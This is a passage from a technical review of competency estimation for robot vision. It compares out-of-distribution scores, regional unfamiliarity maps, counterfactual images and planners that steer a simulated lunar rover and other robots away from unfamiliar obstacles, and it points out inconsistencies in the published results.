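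| Score | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CANARY | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Two popular OOD detectors did worse than guessing on the transformer, and neither beat softmax on any of the three networks. This matches the park results, where nearest neighbours identified the pavilion almost perfectly but barely separated correct labels from wrong ones.

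CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method, and it resembles PaRCE in combining softmax with a kind of reconstruction error. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from the classifier's features and keeps the remainder. It then measures how far this remainder is from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Both the softmax share and the distance become percentiles among correctly classified validation images, s_m and s_r, where a low value means an unusual image. The final score is

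S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

The weight w can change which of two images the system rates as less trustworthy. Suppose image A has an unusually low softmax share (s_m = 0.2) and ordinary features (s_r = 0.5), while image B has an ordinary share (0.6) and strange features (0.05). With equal weights, the combined values, e raised to the power S, are 0.32 for A and 0.17 for B, so B rates lower. With w = 0.9, they are 0.22 and 0.47, so A rates lower.

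Shin and Kim chose the weight that best separated correctly from wrongly classified familiar images, which gave softmax a weight between 0.70 and 0.95. PaRCE has no such weight. The logarithm of its score is the sum of the logarithms of the softmax probability and the in-distribution term. Since most softmax probabilities are close to 1, their logarithms hardly vary, and the reconstruction loss largely determines the ranking. This probably explains much of why PaRCE was excellent at detecting unfamiliar images in the park but poor at detecting wrong labels. A tuned weight could make it better at detecting wrong labels, but might make it somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

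The gain from combining was small. CANARY improved on softmax by less than 0.01 on each network in the table, and it improved most where softmax was weakest. It matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 test conditions on Shin and Kim's main measure. It cannot catch an image whose features look typical of the wrong class, such as a picture of an astronaut that produces the features of smooth ground.

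### One score or two thresholds

Another way to handle both problems is to use a separate score for each. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if an OOD score passes one threshold and a confidence score, here softmax, passes another. In the park, for example, PaRCE could check for unfamiliar scenes and temperature scaling could check for wrong labels.

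The test used a mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images and counted every accepted OOD image as an error. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best pair of scores reduced the average error among accepted images from 37% to 31% when the OOD images were very different from the training set. When they were similar, the error fell only from 20.3% to 19.6%. Softmax remained one of the strongest single scores.

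The comparison favours two thresholds because it uses the thresholds that work best on the test images, and the additional one can always be set low enough to reject nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer experiment, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar images and then testing on handwritten digits. The F1 score they used runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the system accepts many familiar images and is right about most of what it accepts. Two thresholds scored 26.0, compared with 24.4 for softmax alone and 24.9 for the OOD score alone. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the pair would have scored 31.9. So choosing them on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while using both scores instead of one raised it by at most 1.6.

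## Which part of the scene does the robot fail to understand?

A low competency score for a whole image shows that something is wrong, but not where. If an astronaut stands on the left of the picture and the ground on the right is familiar, a rover could pass on the right. In Pohland and Tomlin's lunar driving trials, a rover that used only the image score rarely hit anything, but it reached its goal in 10% of trials and ran out of time in the rest. With a score for each region of the image, it reached the goal in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on how the planner used the scores.

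### Five ways to find the unfamiliar region

Before they built the map for these trials, Pohland and Tomlin compared five ways of finding the part of an image that lowers its competency score. They were still computing the score from Mahalanobis distances. One method, cropping, cuts the image into a grid and scores each cell as if it were a whole image. The other four divide the image into segments, which are connected areas of similar appearance.

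Masking hides everything except one segment and scores what is left, while perturbation hides only that segment and checks whether the score rises. Suppose an image with an astronaut scores 0.20. If blurring the astronaut raises the score to 0.85, but blurring a patch of ground raises it only to 0.21, the astronaut is the likely cause of the low score. If there are two astronauts, though, blurring only one may barely change the score because the other is still visible.

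Competency gradients measure how strongly the competency score responds to a small change in each pixel, averaged over each segment, without hiding any part of the image. The reconstruction method blanks out a segment, has an autoencoder fill the gap using the features that the classifier extracts, and measures how much the result differs from the original. It does not use the competency score.

To test the methods, Pohland and Tomlin marked by hand the pixels that showed something absent from the training images. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy over all pixels, the share of unfamiliar pixels the method found, and the time per image on a laptop-class processor.

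| Method | Lunar | Speed limit signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71% / 70% / 1.5 s | 22% / 54% / 24 s | 38% / 48% / 0.26 s |
| Masking | 84% / 33% / 0.15 s | 48% / 20% / 5.2 s | 35% / 29% / 0.30 s |
| Perturbation | 84% / 30% / 0.12 s | 84% / 32% / 5.2 s | 38% / 22% / 0.33 s |
| Gradients | 82% / 51% / 0.07 s | 84% / 61% / 0.32 s | 77% / 81% / 0.13 s |
| Reconstruction | 96% / 89% / 0.08 s | 92% / 58% / 0.11 s | 76% / 79% / 0.05 s |

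The accuracy figures overstate how well most of these methods work. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on unfamiliar and familiar pixels, weighted by the number of each. For most of the methods, the published rates imply that unfamiliar objects cover about 15% of the lunar pixels, and that the digit 2 on the 20 km/h signs covers between 3% and 4% of the sign pixels. A map that marked every pixel as familiar would therefore be about 85% accurate on the moon and 96% accurate on the signs. Only reconstruction is more accurate than that on the moon, and no method is on the signs, where about three quarters of the pixels that reconstruction flagged as unfamiliar were familiar.

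In the park, about two thirds of the pixels are unfamiliar, and only the gradient and reconstruction maps do better than one that flags every pixel. Averaging these two maps raises accuracy to 80%. The combined map flags 90% of the unfamiliar pixels, but also 38% of the familiar ones.

Masking often gave the astronauts and buildings higher familiarity scores than they should have had. One likely reason is that hiding most of a picture creates a new kind of unfamiliar image. A rock surrounded by flat grey resembles nothing in the training set, so the score may be low whatever the visible segment contains. Pohland and Tomlin tried hiding the rest of the image with blurring, noise and several plain colours, and kept whichever worked best.

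All the methods had trouble with unfamiliar things that look like familiar ones. Gradients missed dark structures that blended into the lunar shadows, and often gave more weight to the 0 on a 20 km/h sign than to the 2. In the park, both gradients and reconstruction tended to miss gravel, which looks like the dirt and short grass in the training images.

Class activation maps, a standard tool for explaining image classifiers, don't reliably find the unfamiliar parts of an image. They highlight the pixels that led to a prediction, which aren't necessarily the ones that make it unreliable. None of the ten versions tested found more than 39% of the unfamiliar pixels in the moon images or 33% in the park images. One version, LayerCAM, did about as well as gradients on the sign images, probably because a sign classifier has to use the digits anyway.

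### How PaRCE builds a regional competency map

The regional map in Pohland and Tomlin's PaRCE work developed from the reconstruction method. It starts with Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's 2004 segmentation algorithm, which first treats each pixel as its own region, then merges neighbouring regions when the contrast across their boundary is small compared with the contrast inside them. The algorithm is fast and needs no training, but it does not recognise objects.

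The system then hides one segment, and an inpainting network trained to complete pictures of familiar scenes fills it in. The loss is the average difference between the original and filled-in pixels inside that segment. PaRCE converts this loss into a probability much as it does for a whole image, by comparing it with the losses of segments from held-out familiar images. Pohland and Tomlin calibrate the scores again for segments. The system repeats this process for every segment to produce the regional competency map.

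Scoring segments separately makes small objects much easier to detect. In the earlier example, the astronaut covered 1% of the image and added only 0.0025 to its mean squared error. Within the astronaut's segment, the error was 0.25, a hundred times as large.

This works only if the segments match the objects. If the algorithm merges the astronaut with a patch of ground nine times as large, and the network fills in the ground perfectly, the error drops to 0.025. Splitting the astronaut into many small pieces can also lower the error, because white suit surrounds each gap and the network may fill it in correctly.

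A regional score is best read as a measure of how familiar the region is. Its meaning differs slightly from that of an image score because the classifier gives one label to the whole image, so a single rock has no label that could be right or wrong.

### PaDiM and other anomaly maps

Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with seven methods developed to locate defects in images for factory inspection. PaDiM describes each position in an image by features from a pretrained network, fits a Gaussian to the training features at that position, and measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new image's features from that Gaussian. FastFlow replaces the Gaussian with a normalizing flow. In Student-Teacher matching, one network learns to imitate another's features on familiar images, and regions where it fails to match them count as unfamiliar. Reverse Distillation also compares two networks' features, but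 the second network reconstructs the first's features from a compressed code.

The table shows how well each map separates pixels in familiar images from unfamiliar pixels. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the false positive rate at 95% detection.

| Method | Time per lunar image | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRCE | 0.12 s | 0.98 / 6% | 0.89 / 54% | 0.74 / 94% |
| PaDiM | 0.03 s | 0.98 / 7% | 0.86 / 42% | 0.84 / 73% |
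| FastFlow | 0.04 s | 0.97 / 15% | 0.77 / 78% | 0.83 / 72% |
| Student-Teacher | 0.01 s | 0.95 / 33% | 0.69 / 72% | 0.92 / 39% |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.08 s | 0.95 / 10% | 0.62 / 79% | 0.77 / 72% |

On lunar images, PaRCE and PaDiM are practically tied, and PaDiM is almost five times faster. On park images, PaRCE must flag 94% of the familiar pixels to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which is about the same as flagging at random. Student-Teacher matching is clearly the best method on park images but is mediocre on sign images.

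GANomaly and DRAEM, two other methods, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.68. PatchCore, the last method, has contradictory results. Its AUROC on the lunar images is 0.59, which is impossible with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.94. Its poor AUROC values may therefore come from a problem in the evaluation rather than in the method.

A planner mostly needs to compare regions within one image, which is harder. Pohland and Tomlin also tested this by comparing the familiar and unfamiliar pixels of OOD images. Several of their AUROC values for this test are too high to be compatible with the published distances, so the distances are more reliable. In the lunar images, PaRCE has the largest distance, 0.87, compared with 0.80 for PaDiM. In the park images, no method exceeds 0.36, and PaRCE reaches only 0.16. This means that even at the best threshold, the share of unfamiliar pixels flagged by PaRCE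 would be only 16 percentage points higher than the share of familiar pixels flagged.

Pohland and Tomlin prefer PaRCE to PaDiM for navigation because PaRCE's scores lie between 0 and 1, while PaDiM's have no fixed range. This is a fairly weak reason, because one could convert PaDiM's distances to the same range, as PaRCE converts its losses.

### Is the segmentation to blame?

Pohland and Tomlin attribute PaRCE's weak results in the park mainly to the segmentation algorithm, which often divided these more complex pictures in ways that made little sense. They suggest trying a segmentation algorithm made for that environment or a large general-purpose one.

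Poor segmentation is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. PaDiM and FastFlow do not use segments, and they also did much worse in the park than on the moon. The earlier reconstruction method used the same segmentation algorithm, yet it flagged 79% of the unfamiliar park pixels and only 26% of the familiar ones. That 53-point gap is far larger than the later map's gap within OOD images. The comparison is rough because the two tests averaged their results differently, but it suggests that the inpainting network or the conversion to a probability may also contribute to the problem.

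No published work seems to have tested a newer segmentation model inside PaRCE. The closest evidence comes from road scenes, where *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) used the segmentation model SAM3 to clean up anomaly maps. The system first estimates how unusual each image location is by applying normalizing flows to features from pretrained networks. SAM3 then outlines the objects, and the system gives each one the average anomaly score of the locations inside it. The system also uses SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and sets the anomaly score there to the lowest value in the image.

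The segments mostly helped. On one set of road images with small obstacles, averaging within segments raised the average precision from 60 to 77 (out of 100), and clearing the familiar areas raised it to 81. But the false positive rate at 95% detection rose from 2.5% to 11%. On a set with more varied anomalies, both measures improved. The same clean-up raised the average precision of an older method, PixOOD, from 41 to 73 on the small obstacles.

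The main drawback of Delić and colleagues' system is its speed. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which the lunar rover would travel roughly 6 metres at top speed. SAM3 accounts for about three quarters of the processing time. Their images are large, and a rover could save time by using smaller ones or fewer outlines, but PaRCE needs only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for its whole map. The list of familiar areas is also specific to roads, and clearing those areas from the map is risky because an obstacle that SAM3 mistakes for terrain would disappear too.

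Object outlines may not suit the park, where much of what is unfamiliar is ground, such as gravel, rather than separate objects. *FLINT* (2026), a paper on judging whether off-road terrain is passable, describes an alternative called STEGO, which groups pixels by learned visual similarity and, like SAM3, needs no manual labels. Better segments still wouldn't show whether an unfamiliar region matters for driving. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that most methods for finding anomalies in road scenes don't account for this, so a strange shape in the sky can count as much as one on the road.

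### Problems that affect the whole image

Darkness, glare, sensor noise and changes in contrast or saturation affect the whole image, whereas using a regional map assumes that the problem is in a particular part of it. If the map shows low competency everywhere, the planner has no better region to steer towards and no indication of what went wrong.

The map could also show no weak regions when the classifier fails. In a very dark image, the area around a hidden segment is dark too, so the network may fill the gap with something equally dark. Halving the brightness of an image and its reconstruction also halves every difference between them and cuts the squared error to a quarter, so the regional losses could stay low. A low competency score for the whole image combined with a map that shows no weak regions would be a useful hint of this problem, though nobody appears to have tested this.

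### Showing what a better image would look like

For these cases, Pohland and Tomlin used counterfactuals, the similar but high-scoring images described earlier. Editing the pixels directly often produces invisible changes, which explain little. A variant designed to preserve the classifier's features instead of the image's appearance has the same weakness.

Three other methods use PaRCE's autoencoder, which tends to produce images like those in its training set. One uses the autoencoder's reconstruction directly. Latent gradient descent adjusts the image's code step by step until the decoded image scores high enough, with a penalty for moving far from the original code. The nearest-neighbour method replaces the code with the closest one from the calibration images and decodes that.

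Latent gradient descent was the most reliable method overall. It produced a high-scoring image for 98% of the lunar images and all of the signs, compared with 89% and 75% for plain reconstruction and over 99% and 91% for nearest neighbours. It took 1 to 4 seconds per image, while the other two took less than 0.02 seconds. All three made the images more like the calibration set, reducing the Fréchet Inception Distance for the signs from 30 to about 9. The high scores are partly due to the scoring method, because the autoencoder that helps to compute them also produced the images and can probably reconstruct its own output easily.

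The results often corrected the actual problem. Astronauts disappeared, overexposed scenes became darker, and noise vanished. On the 20 km/h signs, a familiar digit replaced the 2.

Pohland and Tomlin tested whether such images help explain a low score by giving them to LLaMA 3.2, a fairly small language model that accepts images. They described the training data to the model, showed it a low-scoring image with or without a counterfactual, and asked for a one-sentence explanation. They judged by hand whether each explanation included the true cause. The table shows the share of correct explanations for the original image alone and with a counterfactual from latent gradient descent.

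| Cause of the low score | Lunar, alone | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, alone | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 1% | 10% | 4% | 21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| Saturation | 1% | 14% | 0% | 12% |
| Noise | 6% | 73% | 10% | 64% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 85% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 19% | 36% | 19% | 30% |

Without a counterfactual, the model did little better than always blaming pixelation, which would be right for one image in six. In the published examples, it described noisy and overexposed pictures as pixelated. Counterfactuals raised the average considerably, but noisy images alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement on the moon pictures and more than four fifths on the sign pictures. For the other causes, most explanations were still wrong. Sometimes the model described an object that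 was not in the picture, or got the difference backwards and blamed low contrast when the contrast was too high. A newer language model might well do better.

Training the model on 3,000 further examples per dataset, each with the correct explanation, raised its accuracy to between 96% and 100%. After this training, counterfactuals made almost no difference, and they slightly lowered the average on the lunar images. But the examples covered the same six causes as the test, so the model only had to learn to choose among them. The result is little evidence of how well the model would explain a cause outside the list, such as a cracked lens, or a scene that is both dark and noisy.

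Pohland and Tomlin have not yet tested whether counterfactuals help people find the cause of a low score. They also suggest that a robot could use the explanation to correct an image before classifying it, such as by reducing the brightness. That seems reasonable for brightness, but planning a route from the counterfactual itself would be dangerous. The methods that corrected the exposure also erased the astronauts, so a rover that relied on the counterfactual could drive into one.

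## What should the vehicle do when competency is low?

When competency is low, a vehicle can stop, slow down, back up and turn, discard paths that cross unfamiliar ground, switch to another sensor, or ask a person for help. The best response depends largely on whether the problem lies in one part of the scene or affects the whole image. In simulated lunar trials, Pohland and Tomlin compared discarding paths with backing up and turning. Other groups have since tried several of these responses on real robots.

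### The available responses

The simplest response is to stop, usually with a call for help. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, found that when most earlier systems for learned visual navigation detect a failure, they end the run and ask a person to take over. Stopping is safe for a rover on open ground, but not for a car on a motorway. It also doesn't remove the cause of the low competency. If the rover stops in front of an astronaut who isn't moving, the next image will look just as unfamiliar as the last.

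Slowing down keeps the vehicle moving and gives it more time to react. At constant deceleration, halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Richter and Roy's robot drove more slowly in unfamiliar hallways for this reason. The vehicle still needs another way to detect obstacles, though, or it will hit them even at the lower speed.

Backing up and turning gives the camera a different view, which helps when the unfamiliar object is in one direction. It doesn't help with darkness or a dirty lens, because these degrade the view in every direction. Discarding individual paths lets the vehicle keep heading for its goal, but it requires a regional competency map. Switching sensors helps when the camera itself is faulty, as long as the remaining sensors are good enough for the task.

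Some systems choose or create the response while the robot is operating. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP, which compares the current situation with past experience and uses a large language model to select the best fallback. It also describes FORTRESS, which generates a new fallback plan and treats it as safe if it stays away from known failure states. That test is probably weakest in very unfamiliar scenes, where the robot may fail in a way nobody has recorded. A third system in the survey calculates which states the vehicle could reach in the next few moments and switches to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe.

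### From the map to a path

Pohland and Tomlin's most capable planner discards individual paths. It projects each of the 128 sampled six-second paths onto the regional competency map. For every tenth of a second along a path, it looks up the scores of the area the rover's body would cover. The path's score is the lowest score found along it.

The planner then discards every path that scores below 0.8 and chooses the cheapest of the rest. The cost depends on where the path ends:

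cost = 3.0 × (heading error)² + 1.0 × |x distance to goal| + 1.5 × |y distance to goal|.

The heading error is the angle, in radians, between the rover's final heading and the direction of the goal. If no path is left, the rover backs up for one second, then turns away from the low-scoring regions for another second.

Suppose the goal is 20 metres straight ahead, in the x direction, and an astronaut is standing in the way. The table shows four of the sampled paths, with invented competency scores.

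| Path | End point (x, y) in metres | Lowest regional score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4.8, 0 | 0.05 | 15.2 |
| Slight left | 4.6, 1.2 | 0.72 | 18.2 |
| Moderate right | 4.3, −1.8 | 0.91 | 20.9 |
| Sharp right | 3.7, −2.6 | 0.97 | 25.6 |

Without competency scores, the planner would choose the straight path and drive into the astronaut. With them, it discards the first two paths and takes the moderate right turn. It doesn't favor the sharp right turn, despite that path's higher score, because it uses the scores only to rule out paths.

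The rover tends to pass close to unfamiliar objects because the cost function favors direct paths, and the most direct remaining path often just clears the obstacle. The planner checks only the space the rover would occupy, so a small error in the map or the steering could cause a collision. Checking a wider strip around the rover would be a simple fix.

The 0.8 threshold is also hard to interpret. Pohland and Tomlin say the planner keeps the probability of error below a limit the user chooses, but the lowest score on a path doesn't give that probability. A path through five regions that each score 0.85 passes the test. If each score were the probability that a region is harmless, and the regions were independent, the chance that all five are harmless would be 0.85⁵, or about 0.44.

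### Six controllers, 300 runs

Pohland and Tomlin compared six controllers in the lunar simulator. The baseline ignores competency. Another uses only the competency score for the whole image, and backs up and turns whenever that score is too low. Two controllers use only the regional map. One backs up and turns when regions near the rover score too low, while the other discards paths as described above. The remaining two respond in the same ways but consult the map only when the image score is low. Checking the image score first could save time, because the map took 0.42 seconds to compute in these experiments, about 14 times as long as the image score. But these controllers will ignore an object too small to lower the image score.

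Each controller made ten runs in each of five scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the rover had to drive from one side of an astronaut to the other, from behind an astronaut to the front, up to the front of a habitat, around two sets of ladders, or between two sets of ladders.

| Scores used | Response | Reached goal (main table) | Collided (main table) | Reached goal (scenario average) | Collided (scenario average) |
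|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Image | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Map | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% | 84% | 8% |
| Map | Discard paths | 88% | 8% | 92% | 16% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 2% | 76% | 10% |
| Both | Discard paths | 100% | 4% | 92% | 14% |

A collision did not end a run, so a rover could hit something and still count as successful. Without competency scores, at least 32% of runs included a collision and still succeeded. All ten baseline runs between the ladders included a collision, and five of them reached the goal. At the habitat, the baseline reached the goal every time without a collision, so that scenario measures only the drawbacks of caution.

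### Two sets of figures that should match

The table gives two versions of the results because the paper's results are inconsistent. The main-table columns show the published summary, and the scenario averages come from the five tables in the paper's appendix. The two versions should be identical, because Pohland and Tomlin describe the summary as an average across the scenarios, each with ten runs. The versions match for the two controllers without maps but differ for all four with maps. For the controller that uses both scores and discards paths, the summary implies collisions in two of the 50 runs, while the scenario tables imply collisions in seven.

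The average driving times also disagree. The summary gives 66.4 seconds for the controller that uses both scores and turns, but the scenario tables average 71.5 seconds. Pohland and Tomlin may have repeated the trials of the map-based controllers and updated only some of the tables. Their latest revision, from July 2025, still contains both sets of figures. Readers who need exact numbers could check for a corrected table in Pohland's 2026 dissertation on confidence-aware planning, which appears in Berkeley's *Ph.D. Dissertations*.

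The main finding holds in either version. The baseline collided in 35 of 50 runs, and no controller with a map collided in more than eight. The ranking of the map-based controllers is much less certain. According to the summary, using both scores reduces collisions from 8–10% to 2–4%. In the scenario tables, however, the controller that uses only the map and turns has the fewest collisions of the map-based controllers. Samples of 50 are also small for comparisons this close. Seven collisions in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 26%.

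### Why the image score alone leaves the rover stranded

The image score doesn't show the clear path beside an unfamiliar object, so the rover backs up and turns until the object is out of the camera's view. When it heads for the goal again, the object often comes back into view, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. At the planner's top turn rate, the rover turns about 23 degrees in one second, so it may need several rounds of backing up and turning to get a single astronaut out of view.

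The rover got past the astronauts in five of 20 runs but never reached the goal in the other three scenarios. The habitat was particularly hard because the goal lay in front of it, so the rover could hardly face the goal without also facing the habitat. The 4% collision rate is therefore a poor measure of how well this controller drives, since a parked rover would have a rate of zero.

### Turning away between two sets of ladders

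The regional map solves most of this problem because it shows the rover which side the unfamiliar object is on. Turning away still fails when unfamiliar objects are on both sides. If the rover turns away from the ladders on its left, it faces the ladders on its right and has to turn back. The turning controllers check for low-scoring regions nearby but not for a safe path between them.

In the scenario tables, the turning controllers got through the gap in five of 20 runs. The path-discarding controllers got through in 17 of 20, since a path straight through the gap can stay entirely on familiar ground. In the other four scenarios, each type of controller reached the goal in 75 of 80 runs, so the overall advantage of discarding paths in reaching the goal comes entirely from the gap scenario.

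All five successful runs by the turning controllers came from the controller that used only the map. The controller that used both scores failed in all ten of its runs, even though it should turn less often, since it responds only when both scores are low. Pohland and Tomlin do not explain this result.

In the two ladder scenarios, the path-discarding controllers collided more often (14 of 40 runs) than the turning controllers (eight of 40). One likely reason is that the path-discarding controllers pass close to obstacles. Ladders may also be harder to mark on the map than an astronaut or a building, because they are thin and the ground visible between the rungs is familiar. Of the 24 runs in which a map-based controller collided, 22 involved ladders.

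### What the planner leaves out

Pohland and Tomlin attribute the remaining collisions partly to errors in the competency estimates and partly to the rover's lack of memory. Its camera faces forwards and has a narrow field of view, so a ladder can leave the picture before the rear of the rover has passed it. The next map shows only familiar ground, and the rover may turn towards its goal and into the ladder. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that the rover store the scores of nearby regions that are no longer visible. To do this, it would have to attach each score to a place on the ground instead of a place in the image, and track its own movement accurately.

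The planner also treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous. It makes sense to avoid an astronaut but not a harmless patch of oddly coloured soil, and a rover that has to dock with a habitat must eventually approach it. This is what *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* calls over-pessimism, which leads to needlessly inefficient paths. Pohland and Tomlin propose that the vehicle could sometimes explore unfamiliar regions cautiously and learn from them, much as Richter and Roy's robot did.

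The opposite mistake is also possible, because familiar ground can be dangerous. The perception model's training images include crater edges, so the map should score them highly, and the published cost function has no penalty for driving over them. The trials therefore test how well the rover avoids unfamiliar objects, not whether it can use its terrain labels to drive safely.

The published planner also has no rule for giving up and calling for help, so in darkness the rover may repeatedly back up and turn without improving its view.

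All of these trials took place in a simulator with only a few kinds of unfamiliar object. On a real vehicle, wheels slip, dust settles on the lens and the predicted path is less accurate. These problems matter more when the planner leaves no margin around obstacles.

### Backing away on a real robot

InFeR is the closest real-world counterpart to the turning controllers, and it does have a rule for giving up. Wang and colleagues tested it on Spot, the four-legged robot, with three cameras that together cover 140 degrees. They retrained the robot's steering network so that its internal code for a familiar image stays close to a standard normal distribution. The system then measures how far the code for a new image departs from that distribution. For a code consisting of one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the measure is

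score = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A familiar image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9 would score 0.14, while an unfamiliar one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 4.8. The threshold comes from the scores on familiar drives.

InFeR uses Grad-CAM, a type of class activation map, to find which part of the image is unfamiliar. Such maps were poor at locating unfamiliar objects in Pohland and Tomlin's tests, where they explained the predicted label. Wang and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the unfamiliarity score itself, which suits the task better. The system divides the resulting heatmap into left, centre and right. If the right side looks unfamiliar, the robot turns left, and if the left side does, it turns right. Otherwise it replays its recent actions backwards to retrace its path. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

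The right response depends on the failure. If a person suddenly steps close to the robot, it should back away and then carry on. If its camera is blacked out or it reaches a dead end, it should ask for human help, since no short manoeuvre will solve the problem. With InFeR, Spot completed a difficult 300-metre route, partly indoors and partly outdoors, without intervention. That is encouraging, but one route gives little evidence of how often the system fails. InFeR's recovery rule also resembles the one that failed between the ladders, so it might fail too in a narrow gap with unfamiliar objects on both sides.

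Wang and colleagues also found that reconstruction-based detectors were poor at detecting blocked paths with few visual features. This may be why a similar score missed so many crashes in McAllister and colleagues' recordings.

### Walking without the camera

When the camera itself is at fault, a robot may be able to do without it. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, to ignore its depth camera when the images become unreliable and walk using only its sense of its own joints and body movement.

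The training has two stages, both in simulation. First, a "teacher" controller learns to walk with an exact map of the terrain. The training program hides the map at random, so the teacher also learns to walk without it. A "student" controller then learns to imitate the teacher using depth images, some of them deliberately corrupted. From each image, the student predicts the terrain features that the teacher would have used, along with a measure ℓ of its own uncertainty. The training loss for each feature is

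½ (error² × e^(−ℓ) + ℓ).

Raising ℓ from 0 to 1.39 lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.19 for an error of 2, but raises it from 0.005 to 0.69 for an error of 0.1. The student therefore minimizes its loss by predicting high uncertainty only when its errors are likely to be large.

A small additional network uses this uncertainty and other signals to compute a score between 0 and 1, which determines whether the robot uses the camera. The robot stops using the camera when the score drops below 0.5 and starts again only when it reaches 0.8. If the scores are 0.7, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85, the robot ignores the camera for three steps. With a single threshold of 0.5, it would ignore the camera for only one. The second threshold keeps the robot from switching back and forth between two ways of walking when the score hovers around 0.5. The lunar rover has a single threshold of 0.8 and could also benefit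 from a second one.

In simulated tests with badly corrupted depth images, PROOF crossed the terrain in 95% of episodes on ascending stairs and in 99% to 100% on rough ground, slopes and descending stairs. A version without the uncertainty measure and the switch succeeded in 73% to 96% of episodes. A version whose teacher had never practised without the terrain map failed every time, which suggests the fallback needs as much training as normal operation.

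The real robot also kept walking stably when its camera was heavily covered or the light changed sharply. But the simulated tests with corrupted images left out wide gaps, narrow beams and high platforms, because the robot can't prepare for a jump without seeing the terrain. If it loses its camera in front of a gap, it should stop or take another route.

### Wider margins and measured obstacles

A planner can also adjust how cautiously it drives instead of discarding a path outright. Research in Estonia's *A robot that knows what it doesn't know* (2026) describes a system from the University of Tartu that navigates with one ordinary camera. For each proposed movement, a network predicts a range of plausible distances to the nearest obstacle. The planner keeps a wider margin in directions where the range is wide and drives faster where it is narrow. During training, the system converts the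 predicted range into an estimate of risk and compares that estimate with whether the route was safe, which corrects both overconfidence and excessive caution.

The Tartu group tested the system on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter in cluttered rooms. It had about a quarter as many collisions as a version without this calibration step and, at best, a seventh as many as a conventional navigation system. Like the lunar rover, it has no memory of earlier views, so it sometimes hesitates in tight spaces.

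A robot that can measure distances directly may avoid many unfamiliar obstacles without estimating competency. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a humanoid robot with a laser scanner had learned to avoid simple geometric shapes. It was then tested on ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out of them and, separately, on thin tubes hanging at head height. Over ten runs in each setting, it hit the ladders twice and the hanging tubes four times. With a safety filter that corrects movement commands before the robot gets too close to an obstacle, it had no collisions.

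A similar filter might have kept the lunar rover off the ladders, where its map-based controllers had nearly all their collisions. It would help less with hazards that have no solid shape to measure, such as loose soil that looks as flat as the ground around it.

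## Should a robot measure unfamiliarity or predict its own failures?

An unfamiliarity score compares a new image with the training images. Another approach collects cases in which perception failed and trains a second model to predict new failures. This model can predict failures in ordinary scenes, such as a blank white wall, and can learn to ignore unfamiliar features that are harmless. But it needs examples of failure to learn from, and it may miss kinds that are absent from its training data. Researchers have obtained these examples using better sensors, human supervisors and simulators.

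### Learning where an obstacle detector errs

A robot with two cameras can measure distance by matching points between the two images. This fails on blank walls, which have no distinct points to match, and on shiny floors, where a reflection can look like a hole. In *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance), Rabiee and Biswas (2019) trained a network to predict where in an image an obstacle detector that uses this method will err, and in what way.

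For training, they added a depth sensor to the robot and treated its readings as the truth. For each point on a grid covering the ground ahead, their program checks whether the cameras and the depth sensor find the surrounding 10 centimetres clear. If only the cameras report an obstacle, it is a false alarm, and the robot may brake unnecessarily. If only the depth sensor reports one, the cameras have missed an obstacle, and the robot may hit it. When the two agree, the program counts the cameras as correct. It then cuts out the patch of the image around the point, and the network learns to predict the outcome from that patch. This training requires no hand-labelled images or crashes, and other robots can use the trained network without a depth sensor.

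The result is close to a direct estimate of competency. Suppose the network gives a patch a probability of 0.60 for ground correctly reported as clear, 0.10 for an obstacle correctly detected, 0.05 for a phantom obstacle and 0.25 for an overlooked one. The competency there is 0.70, the sum of the two correct outcomes, and most of the remaining probability is for overlooking an obstacle, the more dangerous error.

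Rabiee and Biswas collected about 6 million patches over more than 1.4 kilometres of driving, indoors and outdoors. On separate drives, the network predicted the outcome with an average accuracy of about 90%. They also ran each patch through the network 20 times with dropout. When they discarded the 30% of patches on which the 20 predictions disagreed most, accuracy rose above 96%. A failure predictor can therefore use a probabilistic method to check its own predictions. But the test drives covered the same types of terrain as the training drives, so they don't show how well the network performs in new surroundings.

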